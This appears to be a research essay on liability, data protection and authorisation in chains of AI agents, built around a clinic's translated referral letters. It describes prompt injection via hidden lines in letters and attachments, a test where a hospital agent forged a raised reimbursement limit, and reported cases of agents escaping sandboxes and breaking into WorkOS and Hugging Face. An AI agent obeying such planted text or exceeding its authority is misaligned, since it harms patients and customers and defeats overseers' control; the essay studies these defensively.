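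A marketplace could check that too, if it admitted only services that met its security standards and accepted its rules. The official MCP Registry does not work this way. Such a marketplace would not reduce the number of agreements in the example above, because the clinic and the 155 services would each sign with the marketplace, making 156 agreements instead of 155. It would reduce the number if any member could call any other, because the same 156 agreements would cover all 12,090 possible pairs of members.

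The clinic's simplest option is a list of approved services, with every agent in the chain limited to using those. The list must cover the whole chain, because one that stopped at B would not have kept the letters from D. Somebody also has to update it whenever an approved company changes its own suppliers, as Salesloft did. Sometimes an agent will need a service that isn't on the list and will have to stop and ask. That seems a minor drawback for referral letters, which can usually wait an hour, but it is a much bigger one for a shopping agent, which is useful only because it can search an open market.

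An agent can therefore choose services at run time and still comply with both laws if it chooses from a closed list. It cannot comply with both if it chooses freely among unfamiliar services, at least when the task involves patients' data.

### Instructions in ordinary language

The GDPR allows a processor to handle data only on the controller's documented instructions, and HIPAA allows a business associate to use data only as its agreement permits. Both rules work best if the instructions reach each company in the same form, but agents write a new request each time they pass work to another service.

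Suppose the clinic tells A to have a letter translated, keep it inside the EU and delete every copy within a day. A's agent asks B's to "translate this medical letter and treat it as confidential". B's agent asks D's tool to convert a scan. Every request is on record somewhere, so in a sense the instructions are all documented. But D doesn't know about the one-day limit and keeps the letter for a month.

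If the companies have proper contracts, the limit still binds D, because the flow-down duty applies whatever a request says. An instruction that exists only in the task is easier to lose. A doctor might type "leave out this patient's name", and A's agent might omit this instruction when it writes to B. B would then have followed the only request it received. A would be at fault, but the clinic could show this only by comparing the requests in order.

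Instructions can also enter the chain from outside. A referral letter might contain a line in tiny print instructing any AI system that reads it to send the patient's full history to a certain address. A's agent may obey, because a language model receives the letter and its real instructions as the same kind of text. This is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way to bypass authorisation, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. The attacker needs no password, since A's agent already has permission to open the file and send messages.

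This case is easier to handle in law than in technology. The clinic never gave the instruction, so A processed the data without one and probably also failed in its duty to keep the data secure.

Companies can protect an instruction outside the conversation by writing it into the contract, building it into the system's settings, or attaching the clinic's exact words to every request. Sun and colleagues' experiment on fading warnings supports attaching the exact words. Technical controls can also limit what each hop may do. All of these methods suit plain prohibitions, such as a ban on keeping copies. They are much less useful for an instruction that calls for judgement, such as "send only what the translator needs", because each agent must still decide what that means for each letter.

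### How long does news of a breach take?

Suppose D discovers its leak on 1 January and each company uses the full 60 days that HIPAA allows. B hears on 2 March, A on 1 May and the clinic on 30 June. The patients get their letters on 29 August, 240 days after the discovery.

Sixty days is only the outer limit under HIPAA, so no one is entitled to wait that long. The total also shrinks if one company is the legal agent of the one above it. If A is the clinic's legal agent, their two periods run at the same time and the patients must be told by 30 June. If every contractor were the legal agent of the company above it, D's discovery would arguably start all the periods at once, and the limit for the whole chain would be 60 days. That would require more control over D than the clinic and its vendors are likely to have.

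The GDPR gives processors no fixed deadline in days, so nobody can calculate the maximum total delay along a chain. "Without undue delay" is meant to be stricter than 60 days, but it is easier to argue about. Contracts can set a fixed deadline. If each contract in the chain required a report within 48 hours, the clinic would hear within six days of D's discovery, and the authority normally within nine.

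Both laws depend on companies passing on news of a breach, which MMG Fusion failed to do. If a company in the chain stays silent, D can still notify the clinic directly, but only if D knows the clinic's name. In the largest recent breach of a connected AI tool, companies outside the usual reporting line did much of the notifying.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an online chat tool that Salesloft sells to companies. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes it as part of a sales platform with dozens of AI agents that research customers and identify likely buyers. Drift needs a client's customer records to be useful, and many clients keep those in Salesforce, a separate company's database. These clients gave Drift a Salesforce token, which is a digital key that lets one program into another without a password.

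In August 2025 a hacker obtained these tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the thefts for Google's threat intelligence group in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the hacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the clients' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems. The hacker didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's own platform, because the tokens worked as the clients had intended.

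On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft initially indicated that clients who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the hacker had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google accounts, and it advised clients to treat every token they had ever given Drift as stolen. PLANSPONSOR's *OneDigital Latest to Warn Clients of Salesforce Data Breach* (2026) reports that more than 700 organisations were affected.

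Google, Salesforce and Salesloft all notified clients quickly, so clients did not depend on Salesloft alone. The software company AppFolio and the investment adviser OneDigital both received notice on 22 August, two days after the tokens stopped working, and OneDigital's notice came from Salesforce.

The people whose data the hacker took waited much longer to be told. *Incident Notification* (Hoffman, 2025), a letter from AppFolio's lawyer to Iowa's attorney general, explains that AppFolio spent 27 days working out whose details were involved. It could establish where in its records the hacker had looked, but not which records the hacker had taken. It concluded that the hacker may have obtained the names and Social Security numbers of 799 people in Iowa, and it began posting letters on 6 October, 45 days after it first heard of the incident. OneDigital's breach involved up to 28,414 people,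 according to PLANSPONSOR, and the company began sending letters to Maine residents on about 8 April 2026, after 229 days.

HIPAA's 60-day limit is a useful comparison, though the law did not govern these notices. AppFolio would have met the limit, while OneDigital would have missed it by 169 days unless it could show that it discovered the breach later. Almost all of the delay arose within each client rather than between companies, so shorter deadlines for contractors would have helped these people very little, and better records of what left each account would have helped more.

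In October 2025 a group of victims sued both Salesloft and AppFolio in a federal court in Georgia. Caulder (2025), in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*, reports that the proposed class had more than 72,000 members, who had dealt with AppFolio's customers in the real estate industry. They were in much the same position as the clinic's patients. Someone who rented a flat might know the landlord's name and might conceivably have heard of AppFolio, but had no reason to know that AppFolio used a chat tool called Drift.

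So far, the clients seem to have paid most of the publicly known costs. AppFolio bought each person it notified a year of credit monitoring, and OneDigital bought several months. There is no sign of a ruling or a payout in the Georgia case. Salesforce told its customers in October that it would not pay the hackers a ransom, according to Bloomberg's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won’t Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025).

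The victims may also struggle to reach trial. US federal courts hear a claim for damages only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a suit over a cryptocurrency ATM operator's data breach, which affected about 26,000 people (Orrick, *Court rules ‘speculative’ identity theft risk insufficient for standing*, 2026). In August a Maryland judge dismissed a similar case against Healthcare Interactive, a health technology provider. Six of the 17 named plaintiffs had described specific harms, but none of the six could tie those harms to the breach (Mealey's, *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability*, 2026). People whose data has leaked in several breaches will often have that problem.

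After a separate series of thefts in 2025, victims tended to sue the company that held their data, such as the insurer Allianz, rather than Salesforce. Callers had tricked employees of Salesforce's clients into approving a fake app, which then copied the clients' data. The Drift thefts required no trick on the clients' staff, according to Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025). In December a panel of federal judges declined to combine the suits over the phone scams. Most of the complaints did not mention Salesforce, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025). However, a California judge consolidated 13 class actions against Salesforce in January 2026, the Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026) reports.

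No agent chose Drift at run time. Each client had picked it in advance and connected it on purpose, and a list of approved services would have included it. The clients' mistake, if they made one, was to give a chat tool a key that opened so much. Similar breaches followed in 2026:

- In April the web hosting company Vercel traced a break-in to a small AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. According to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), the tool had hundreds of users across many organisations.
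- In June an intruder used the connections of Klue, a market intelligence service, to reach its clients' sales data. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, reports that Klue updated its clients directly after detecting the intruder on 12 June, but explained the breach publicly only a week later, when security firms had already begun to publish their own reports.

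### Harm that has nothing to do with personal data

Suppose the clinic also lets A's agent order supplies. The agent passes the order to a purchasing service, which orders 20 pallets of gloves instead of 20 boxes, and the clinic loses 30,000. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR covers this loss because no personal data leaked. They also cover the missed allergy only partly, since they do little about mistranslation.

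Cases like these will become more common as agents act as well as read, a shift already visible in Stein's download figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes access control, which limits the data a system may see, from "action control", which limits what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. HIPAA and the GDPR mostly concern access control, but a purchasing agent that sees only the right data can still wrongly order 20 pallets.

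Theft can also cause purely financial harm. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) describes hackers who steal access tokens for AI services to run models on someone else's account, which is called LLM-jacking. If a hacker stole B's token for C's model and used it this way, B would get the bill, even if the hacker never looked at a letter.

Strangers are in the weakest position because they are not part of any chain of contracts. In October 2026 an AI agent pulled customer records out of an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that supplies infrastructure to software developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), WorkOS later said the agent belonged to a security researcher who had been testing it and had not meant it to leave its isolated environment.

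In such a case, data law would put most of the work on the company whose systems the agent entered. If the records had been protected health information, WorkOS would have owed the breach notices, and HIPAA would not have bound the researcher, who was not working for any covered entity. Under the GDPR, the researcher might count as the controller of the records the agent took, but WorkOS would still have its own duties. That is partly fair, because WorkOS listed four security gaps that had let the agent in. But these laws don't settle who should compensate WorkOS.

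Plaintiffs are trying other laws. In September 2026, a public interest group sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, a competitor, also regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

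California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges agents escaped control more than 80 times. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that it relies on the state's law against unfair competition and asks for $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 escapes as separate violations, the penalty would be $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in a July incident cited in the complaint, the penalty would be $1.75 million. Such civil penalties go to the government, not to the companies that the agents entered.

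One can fairly say that privacy laws were never meant to cover gloves or break-ins, and that contract, negligence and product liability exist for other harms. That answer is reasonable for physical injury but weaker for financial loss. The EU's product liability directive does not cover a loss like the clinic's 30,000, and courts in many places are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence. The clinic would therefore depend on its contract with A, subject to any liability cap.

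However, the structure of the two regimes does not depend on personal data. A law could require each company to pass a spending limit down the chain, much as HIPAA requires it to pass down a ban on training. Legislators would have to decide which actions are risky enough to justify such a requirement, and new liability rules might work better.

### Companies that nobody can find or that cannot pay

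HIPAA penalties and GDPR compensation claims both require a defendant who can be identified, located and made to pay. An agent that picks a tool from a registry may learn only the tool's web address and its owner's description of it. The GDPR requires the clinic to record a name and contact person for every processor, which is meant to prevent this problem, but the requirement works only if somebody collects those details before the agent calls the tool.

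WorkOS had the opposite problem of finding out who was behind an agent that had come to it. It noticed the agent on 30 October and learned its origin only because the researcher came forward. A less honest operator, or one who never realised what the agent had done, might have stayed unknown. US procedure offers some help, although a plaintiff still needs one known company to start with. California's complaint against OpenAI also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device there for adding people whose identity emerges later.

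Victims usually bring their first claim against the company they dealt with and may not pursue anyone else. Mercor, which supplies human feedback for training AI, suffered a breach in 2026 through LiteLLM, software that connects programs to many companies' models. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that at least seven class actions had been filed against Mercor by late April. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a less reliable source, reports that one of the first suits named only Mercor, not LiteLLM's maker.

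Small suppliers create a further risk because one may serve hundreds of clients. In the GDPR example, D owed the clinic 140,000 as its share of the loss. If D leaked letters from 700 such clinics, about as many organisations as the Drift breach affected, it would owe 98 million. A lone developer could pay almost none of that. All 700 clinics would discover this at once, and each would have to bear D's share or claim it from A or B, which would face the same claim from their other customers.

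The GDPR's joint and several liability protects the patients against this as long as one responsible company is solvent. The clinic, at least, is easy to find, but a small clinic may not survive paying D's share of the compensation.

Approved lists and marketplaces could deal with much of this by admitting a service only if its owner had proved its identity, given an address where a court can reach it and shown that it had insurance. The cover would have to grow with the number of clients. A policy of 1 million would pay each of the 700 clinics only about 1,400, even though that much cover would look generous for a file converter.

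## How can a chain show who authorised an action and who changed it?

D can use an approved list to check that B is a real company with an address and insurance, but not whether the clinic allowed B to send a particular letter. D will find B's digital credentials valid even if B's request doesn't mention the clinic.

Authentication establishes who is calling a service, and authorisation establishes whether the caller may do what it asks. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) explains why a service at the end of a chain needs both. Even after confirming that B is calling, the service needs to check that the clinic's permission covers the request. It also needs to check who is presenting that permission, since somebody could have copied a genuine one from an earlier request.

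Surapani and colleagues argue that a call with valid credentials but no trail back to a person is more dangerous than a call with no credentials, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

### What goes into a delegation record?

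A delegation record travels with the task and gains an entry at every handoff. Suppose the clinic lets A have a letter translated, on condition that the letter stays in the EU and every company deletes its copy within a day. When A passes the letter to B, A's entry needs five parts.

| Part | Example for the hop from A to B | What others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company A's agent delegates to company B's agent | Who gave the permission and who received it |
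| Scope | Translate this letter, keep it in the EU, delete it within a day, share it only with C | Whether a later request exceeds the task |
| Expiry | 15 minutes from now | Whether the permission is still valid |
| Signature | Made with a private key that only A holds | Whether anybody altered the entry after A signed it |
| Link | A fingerprint of the clinic's entry for A | Where A's own authority came from |

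The fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code computed from the earlier entry. If anybody changes a word of that entry, the code no longer matches it.

D would check B's signature on B's entry, then follow the links back to A's entry and the clinic's. In this example, it would find that A had let B share the letter only with C, so D would have a reason to refuse the letter. B's own software should have detected the problem first.

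A permission may need to end before its expiry time. If the clinic cancels the translation after five minutes, the permission above still looks valid for another ten. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a permission to end when its task ends or its time runs out, whichever comes first. This means every company in the chain has to be told about a cancellation.

### Token exchange and attenuation

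Much of this can build on OAuth, the standard used when you let an app see your calendar. OAuth gives the app a token that lists what the app may do and usually expires.

Token exchange extends this to chains. A presents its token to an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and asks for a new one for B instead of sharing its own. A's token might cover reading all the clinic's letters and filing the results, while B's covers reading one letter and expires after 15 minutes. B can then exchange its token for one that lets D convert the scanned pages and do nothing else.

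This narrowing is called attenuation. The rule is that each hop may pass on no more authority than it received. Token exchange makes attenuation possible, but the server still has to refuse requests for more authority. Other designs build the rule into the token. The holder of a macaroon, one such token, can add restrictions but not remove them. B could add "images only" before passing the macaroon to D, but could not delete "keep it in the EU".

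Describing the task is harder. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "files.read" does not specify which letter may be read, for what purpose or who may see it. A published extension lets tokens carry more detail, but Surapani and colleagues find no shared vocabulary for it. If A writes "translation only" and D's software has no definition of what that includes, D cannot verify that B's request is narrower.

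Darapaneni and colleagues show how attenuation could stop a hidden instruction. In their example, a citizen sends a government revenue office a complaint with an attachment containing a hidden instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the attachment, and a second asks a third to make the payment. The second agent has no authority to make payments, so the handoff software removes that right from the request and allows the third agent only to update the file. The record includes what the second agent requested, what the software granted, and the fact that the instruction came from a retrieved document. An investigator could see from this that somebody had probably tried to manipulate the agents.

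Developers would have to build this themselves. Darapaneni and colleagues looked at five frameworks for building agents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and none enforced attenuation when one agent passed work to another. Neither MCP nor A2A carries a label showing where an instruction originally came from.

A limit's effect also depends on whether it is in a model's instructions or in the software around it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, tested both ways of protecting fields in trade documents. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when its instructions told it to respect the restriction, and in none when software applied the restriction to the tool call. But the software let sensitive values through in all seven cases where they appeared outside the named fields. At the clinic, such a filter could reliably remove a field labelled "patient name" and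 still miss "Mrs Costa reports a rash" in the body of the letter.

### How does the risk grow with each hop?

Darapaneni and colleagues use a simple model to show the value of these checks. It assumes that nobody checks and that, at each hop, there is an 8% chance that the request exceeds the authority of the party making it. The clinic's task reaches D after three hops, so the chance that it stays within the original permission is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or 77.9%. The other 22.1% of tasks end in an action that the clinic never allowed. With eight hops, that share rises to 48.7%.

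If every handoff catches 95% of the excessive requests, the same formula gives about 1.2% for three hops and 3.2% for eight. A final check that stops 90% of the remaining bad actions lowers the eight-hop figure to about 0.3%.

The 8% is illustrative rather than measured, and the model assumes that each hop fails independently, although one malicious letter could mislead several agents in a row. The model's clearest lesson is that shorter chains are safer, which gives B a reason to run its own file converter.

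Permission checks don't stop an agent from misunderstanding its task while staying within its authority. In the same illustration, this happens in 34% of eight-hop tasks, with or without attenuation. The missing allergy is this kind of error, because B and C both had permission to translate the letter.

### An experiment with a chain of four

Donno and colleagues built a chain with several of these protections and attacked it. The chain processes a claim for medical expenses, using invented patient data. A client program starts the claim, and the patient's agent writes an authorisation that specifies the treatment, the beneficiary and a maximum amount. The hospital's agent validates the claim and passes it to the insurer's agent, which makes the decision. The agents communicate through A2A.

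The researchers compared four configurations, each of which kept the protections of the one before and added another.

| Configuration | What it adds | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The ordinary A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| Caller check | A signed statement about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| Authorisation record | Protected evidence of the original permission and the path it took | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
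| Signed requests | A separate signature on the request at each hop | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

All 400 legitimate runs succeeded, 100 in each configuration. The researchers then tried 15 kinds of tampering, each against the layer meant to stop it, and the system rejected 14. It caught a false sender, altered text, a changed amount or beneficiary, an uninvited party in the chain, and an expired permission. It also caught the reuse of an old request or an old authorisation. The researchers ran five of the attacks 100 times each, and the system rejected all 500 attempts.

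In the remaining attack, the researchers widened the scope by adding the right to approve the reimbursement to the permissions the patient's agent had granted the hospital's agent. The software checked that the right parties appeared in the right order, but it had no attenuation check, which would have compared each party's permissions with the next party's. The test covered one component. An outsider without the key that protected the authorisation record could not have used the same attack on the whole system.

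Five milliseconds is short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond, so speed is a weak reason to leave out these checks. However, that figure excludes network time, and one request in twenty took more than 13 milliseconds.

### How 120 euros became 9,000

In a separate experiment, the attacker was the hospital's own agent. The prototype protected the authorisation record with one secret key shared by the components that created or checked such records, including the hospital's agent. The agent raised the maximum amount from 120 to 9,000 euros, used the shared key to recalculate the record's protective code, and signed the new request with its own key. The request passed every check, including the insurer's.

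The shared key worked as designed. Several parties held a copy, so it proved that one of them had made the record, but not that the record still contained what the patient's agent had written.

The hospital's signature shows that it sent a request for up to 9,000 euros, but the hospital could say that it received that figure from the patient's agent. The request the hospital received is better evidence of who was at fault. In the fullest configuration, the patient's agent signs that request with its own key, and the signature covers the authorised amount. If the hospital received a request for 9,000 euros, it should be able to produce a copy with the agent's signature, which it could not forge. An investigator could probably settle the dispute this way, provided that the hospital was required to keep the requests it received.

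It would be simpler if the insurer could check the original authorisation. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on it throughout the chain, having each party sign its own delegation, or using tokens whose authority can be reduced but not increased. If the clinic signed a condition, it could reach D unchanged. B might still leave it out, but D could refuse any letter without a signed condition.

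A permission can also change without anybody editing its wording. Lee and Lee made 90 planned edits to a data-sharing agreement and the definitions behind it. Six of the edits changed only how the system classified a field of data. All six changed what the system allowed, but an automated comparison of the policy text detected none of them. If the clinic let B share "administrative data", somebody could add dates of birth to that category without changing the text of the signed permission. A delegation record should therefore identify the version of the definitions it relies on. Lee and Lee would let agents draft such changes but require a human to approve them before they take effect.

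The prototype leaves out much of what makes open chains difficult. All four parties knew the path in advance, and no agent searched for a service or chose one. The prototype also does not cover how companies would distribute, replace and cancel keys. The software loses its record of used requests when it restarts, so someone might then be able to reuse an old one.

Even with perfect signatures, the trail would end at software rather than the patient, because the patient's agent wrote the authorisation. Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that the holder of a key signed something and proving that a person intended the particular action that followed. Cryptography can prove the first. For the second, they suggest asking a human to approve important actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

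### How much of a chain can a log recover?

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how fully responsibility can be traced. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which the log contains the whole chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover.

Suppose D converts ten letters. The records for six of them lead back three hops to the clinic, and the records for the other four stop at B, one hop away. Completeness is 60%, and the average depth is (6 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 10, or 2.2 hops out of a possible 3. The average alone does not show that four of the letters can't be traced to the clinic.

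Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited a deployed system, so there is no typical score to compare this with. They have tested some of the parts, including Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy and writes signed log entries, each linked to the one before. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It recorded which agent made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it. If B installed Aegis, the log would show that B had called D, but might not show that the work came from the clinic.

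They also tried to recover the chain without logs, by hiding a statistical pattern in the text each agent writes. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, it named the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, though the other methods they tried reached at most 4%. B could use this method to identify C's work only if C had agreed beforehand to add the pattern.

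Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of techniques against seven requirements for controlling agents. Several did fairly well at tracing an action to a person within one organisation. Tracing broke down between organisations, because each keeps its own log and nobody is responsible for joining them. A, B and D could each keep an excellent log, and the patients could still be unable to find out who authorised an action or who changed it.

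### Which agent caused the failure?

Researchers are also training AI to read the transcript of a failed task and identify the mistake that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two scores. Step accuracy is how often the AI finds the exact step, and agent accuracy is how often it names the right agent. Naming the agent is easier, since an agent may act many times in one transcript.

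Early methods did poorly on Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025). The best method for each task named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports a newer method that outperforms those based on language models at finding the step on the same benchmark, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. Zhu attributes much of the language models' difficulty to repetitive and irrelevant log entries. *DCFA* (2026) also reports that existing methods get worse as transcripts get longer.

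These tests are easier than the clinic's case in one important way, because the program receives the transcript of the whole system. An investigator would first have to assemble one from the logs of the clinic, A, B and C. The test data are also old. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a set of 184 failed runs, all generated with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's agents probably make different mistakes.

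### Cause is not fault

Even a perfect score would not settle who should pay. *DCFA* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure. For the missing allergy, that is C's translation, but B and the doctor could each have prevented the injury too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may pass such a test, and *ASCon* (2026) allows for more than one faulty agent.

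Transcripts also make it harder to hold a party responsible for something it failed to do. They list what each agent did, so a program that has to pick the step at fault cannot pick a check that nobody carried out. It would probably name C, whose model wrote the faulty text, and overlook B, which never compared the two versions.

The records can show that B sent a letter to D without permission, or that the allergy was in C's input but missing from its output. A court would still have to decide whether B or C was at fault, applying the rules on contract, negligence and product liability.

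### The privacy cost of good records

A complete log is the most useful kind for both an investigator and a thief. Surapani and colleagues warn that it may contain the full task, the agent's reasoning, personal data and details of the access tokens. If A, B, C and D each kept every letter in order to explain their work later, the clinic's patients' letters could leak from four more places. Keeping them would also break the clinic's instruction to delete every copy within a day.

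Nian and colleagues mention redaction, encryption and hashed summaries as ways to reduce this conflict with the GDPR's rule on collecting no more data than necessary. They do not establish which would keep enough detail for an audit.

Fingerprints could help show who left out the allergy. The clinic already has the original letter and the translation it received. C could sign a fingerprint of its output and then delete the text. If the clinic's translation has the same fingerprint, B and A passed it on unchanged, and the omission came from C. If the fingerprints differ, somebody changed the text afterwards, though even a harmless layout change would alter the fingerprint. Only the clinic would need to keep a readable copy.

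This works less well for D, because D needs to know who read the letters rather than who changed them. Access logs can help show this without containing the letters, but D has to keep the logs where an intruder cannot erase them.

### Where the standards stand

No single standard covers the whole chain. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the main candidates as they stood on 16 August 2026, including several from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

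| Standard or draft | What it could do for the clinic | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and token exchange | Give B a narrower permission than A | Published IETF standards |
| OAuth 2.1 | Tighten OAuth's security rules | IETF working-group draft |
| WIMSE | Identify the software making a request, across company boundaries | IETF working-group drafts |
| AIMS | Combine agents' identity, delegated authority and audit duties | One group's IETF draft, not adopted by a working group |
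| OpenID Connect | Confirm which doctor logged in | In use, but it does not authorise an agent's actions |
| MCP authorisation | Control which tools an application may call | Project specification, revised in July 2026 |

MCP's July revision lets an application start with a narrow permission and request more when a task requires it. But the revision covers only the connection between an application and a tool. D could use it to help decide whether to accept B's call, but not to find out what the clinic had allowed.

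The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asks what information should identify an agent, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

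A and B could now start exchanging signed permissions that narrow with each delegation, since they already have a contract and can agree on what the terms mean. D is a tool from a public registry, and B has no assurance that D would read or follow such a permission.

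## What liability rules have been proposed for agent chains?

Signed records can prove that B sent the clinic's letters to D without permission, but a liability rule is still needed to determine who compensates the patients. Researchers have proposed several such rules since late 2025. The rules differ mainly in which company pays first, which also affects how careful each company will be.

Suppose D could secure its server for 1,000 a year, and that an unsecured server has a 2% chance each year of a leak that costs patients 200,000. The expected loss is 4,000 a year, so the security is worth buying. But if D is a lone developer with 20,000 in savings, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 400 a year, so it saves money by leaving the server unsecured. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". Raising D's liability to 2 million would not change its decision.

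Liability deters only companies that can both prevent the harm and pay for it. The clinic may be able to pay 200,000, but it cannot configure D's server. Liability might make the clinic ask A harder questions, which helps only if the clinic can judge the answers. B chose D, knew the letters were medical and could have run its own converter, so making B liable would work well if B had the money.

### Liability firebreaks

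Tomašev and colleagues propose writing "firebreaks" into contracts in advance. These are points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human who set the task for new authority. An agent that accepts liability in effect insures the user against any sub-agent's failure. Because an AI agent has no money of its own, the company that runs it would have to pay.

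Suppose the firebreak is at A. If A's agent accepts, the clinic can claim its loss from A, and A cannot tell the clinic to pursue B or D instead. A could presumably still claim from B, because the paper elsewhere allows a contractor to recover from its own subcontractor. If A's agent halts, the letter is held until someone at the clinic decides whether B may have it.

The paper calls for stricter firebreaks on irreversible tasks, such as sending an email or making a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. It also proposes that routine work run without interruption and that people step in when uncertainty rises, but it sets no exact threshold for halting.

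A's choice would depend largely on price. Suppose one translated letter in a million leads to an injury costing 500,000. Accepting liability then costs A an average of 0.50 per letter, which it can add to its fee. If its agent proposes an unfamiliar translator with 20 times the risk, the average cost rises to 10 per letter, and asking the clinic is probably cheaper. A should also halt if a single loss could exceed its insurance.

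The main weakness is that halting may let A avoid liability too easily. If A's agent asks about three handovers for each of forty letters, the clinic's clerk receives 120 requests in a morning. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without proper checks. If each approval shifted liability to the clinic, A would have a reason to ask about everything, and the clerk would be in the moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid. One solution would be to shift liability only if the approved request named the new company, the data it would receive and the main risk.

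A firebreak in A's contract also protects the clinic rather than its patients. If the clinic did nothing wrong in the leak, the patients may have no claim against it for A to cover. To protect the patients, A would have to extend its promise to them directly.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) removes the option of halting and adds a test of competence. Under its rules, an agent may delegate a task only to an agent that independently holds the certificate for it, and the delegating agent remains liable if the other breaks the task's limits. The chain takes the level of its lowest-certified member. If A and B held level 4 certificates and D held level 1, the chain would count as level 1, so B could not use its own certificate to bring D into level 3 work.

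*RAILS* (2026) describes a system for settling transactions between agents. Each time one agent hands work to another, both sign a new obligation. An agent's record reflects its own work and its choice of subcontractors, including the terms it accepted. B's record would suffer for choosing D even if B's translations were perfect. This gives B a reason to choose carefully but doesn't compensate anyone.

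### Strict liability for the deploying organisation

Under strict liability, the clinic would owe compensation for harm from its agent's work even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The patients already know to sue the clinic, and they would have to prove only that the chain caused their loss. They would not need logs, experts or the names of A's suppliers.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this idea with its "downstream principle". Whoever receives an AI system's output is responsible for accepting it and acting on it, and an agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent. Under this principle, B is responsible for choosing to accept C's translation, and the doctor is responsible for choosing to rely on it.

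Contract law already takes a similar approach. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) cites US statutes from around 2000 that attribute an automated agent's acts to the person who uses it, and a 2024 United Nations model law that does the same for newer systems. It concludes that the principle is clear and that the disputes will be about evidence. That seems too confident for the clinic's case, because these laws determine who is bound when software makes a contract, not who pays when a translation injures a patient.

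*The Agent Economy* (2026) calls a version of the rule "sponsor liability". It objects that sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit what they might owe, which would make the agents less useful. For medical letters, patients may want that tighter control. The paper defines the sponsor as the agent's creator or operator, which could mean A instead of the clinic.

The choice between A and the clinic matters because strict liability works badly when the liable party has little control. The clinic can't inspect D or read the original letters. It can choose a vendor that uses only approved services, but even then a claim for 500,000 could close a small practice. A can build the approved list into its software and spread the cost over all its customers.

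### Joint and several liability for the whole chain

A legislature could instead make every company in the chain liable for the victim's whole loss and leave them to divide it afterwards. This would go further than the GDPR, which lets a company avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible in any way.

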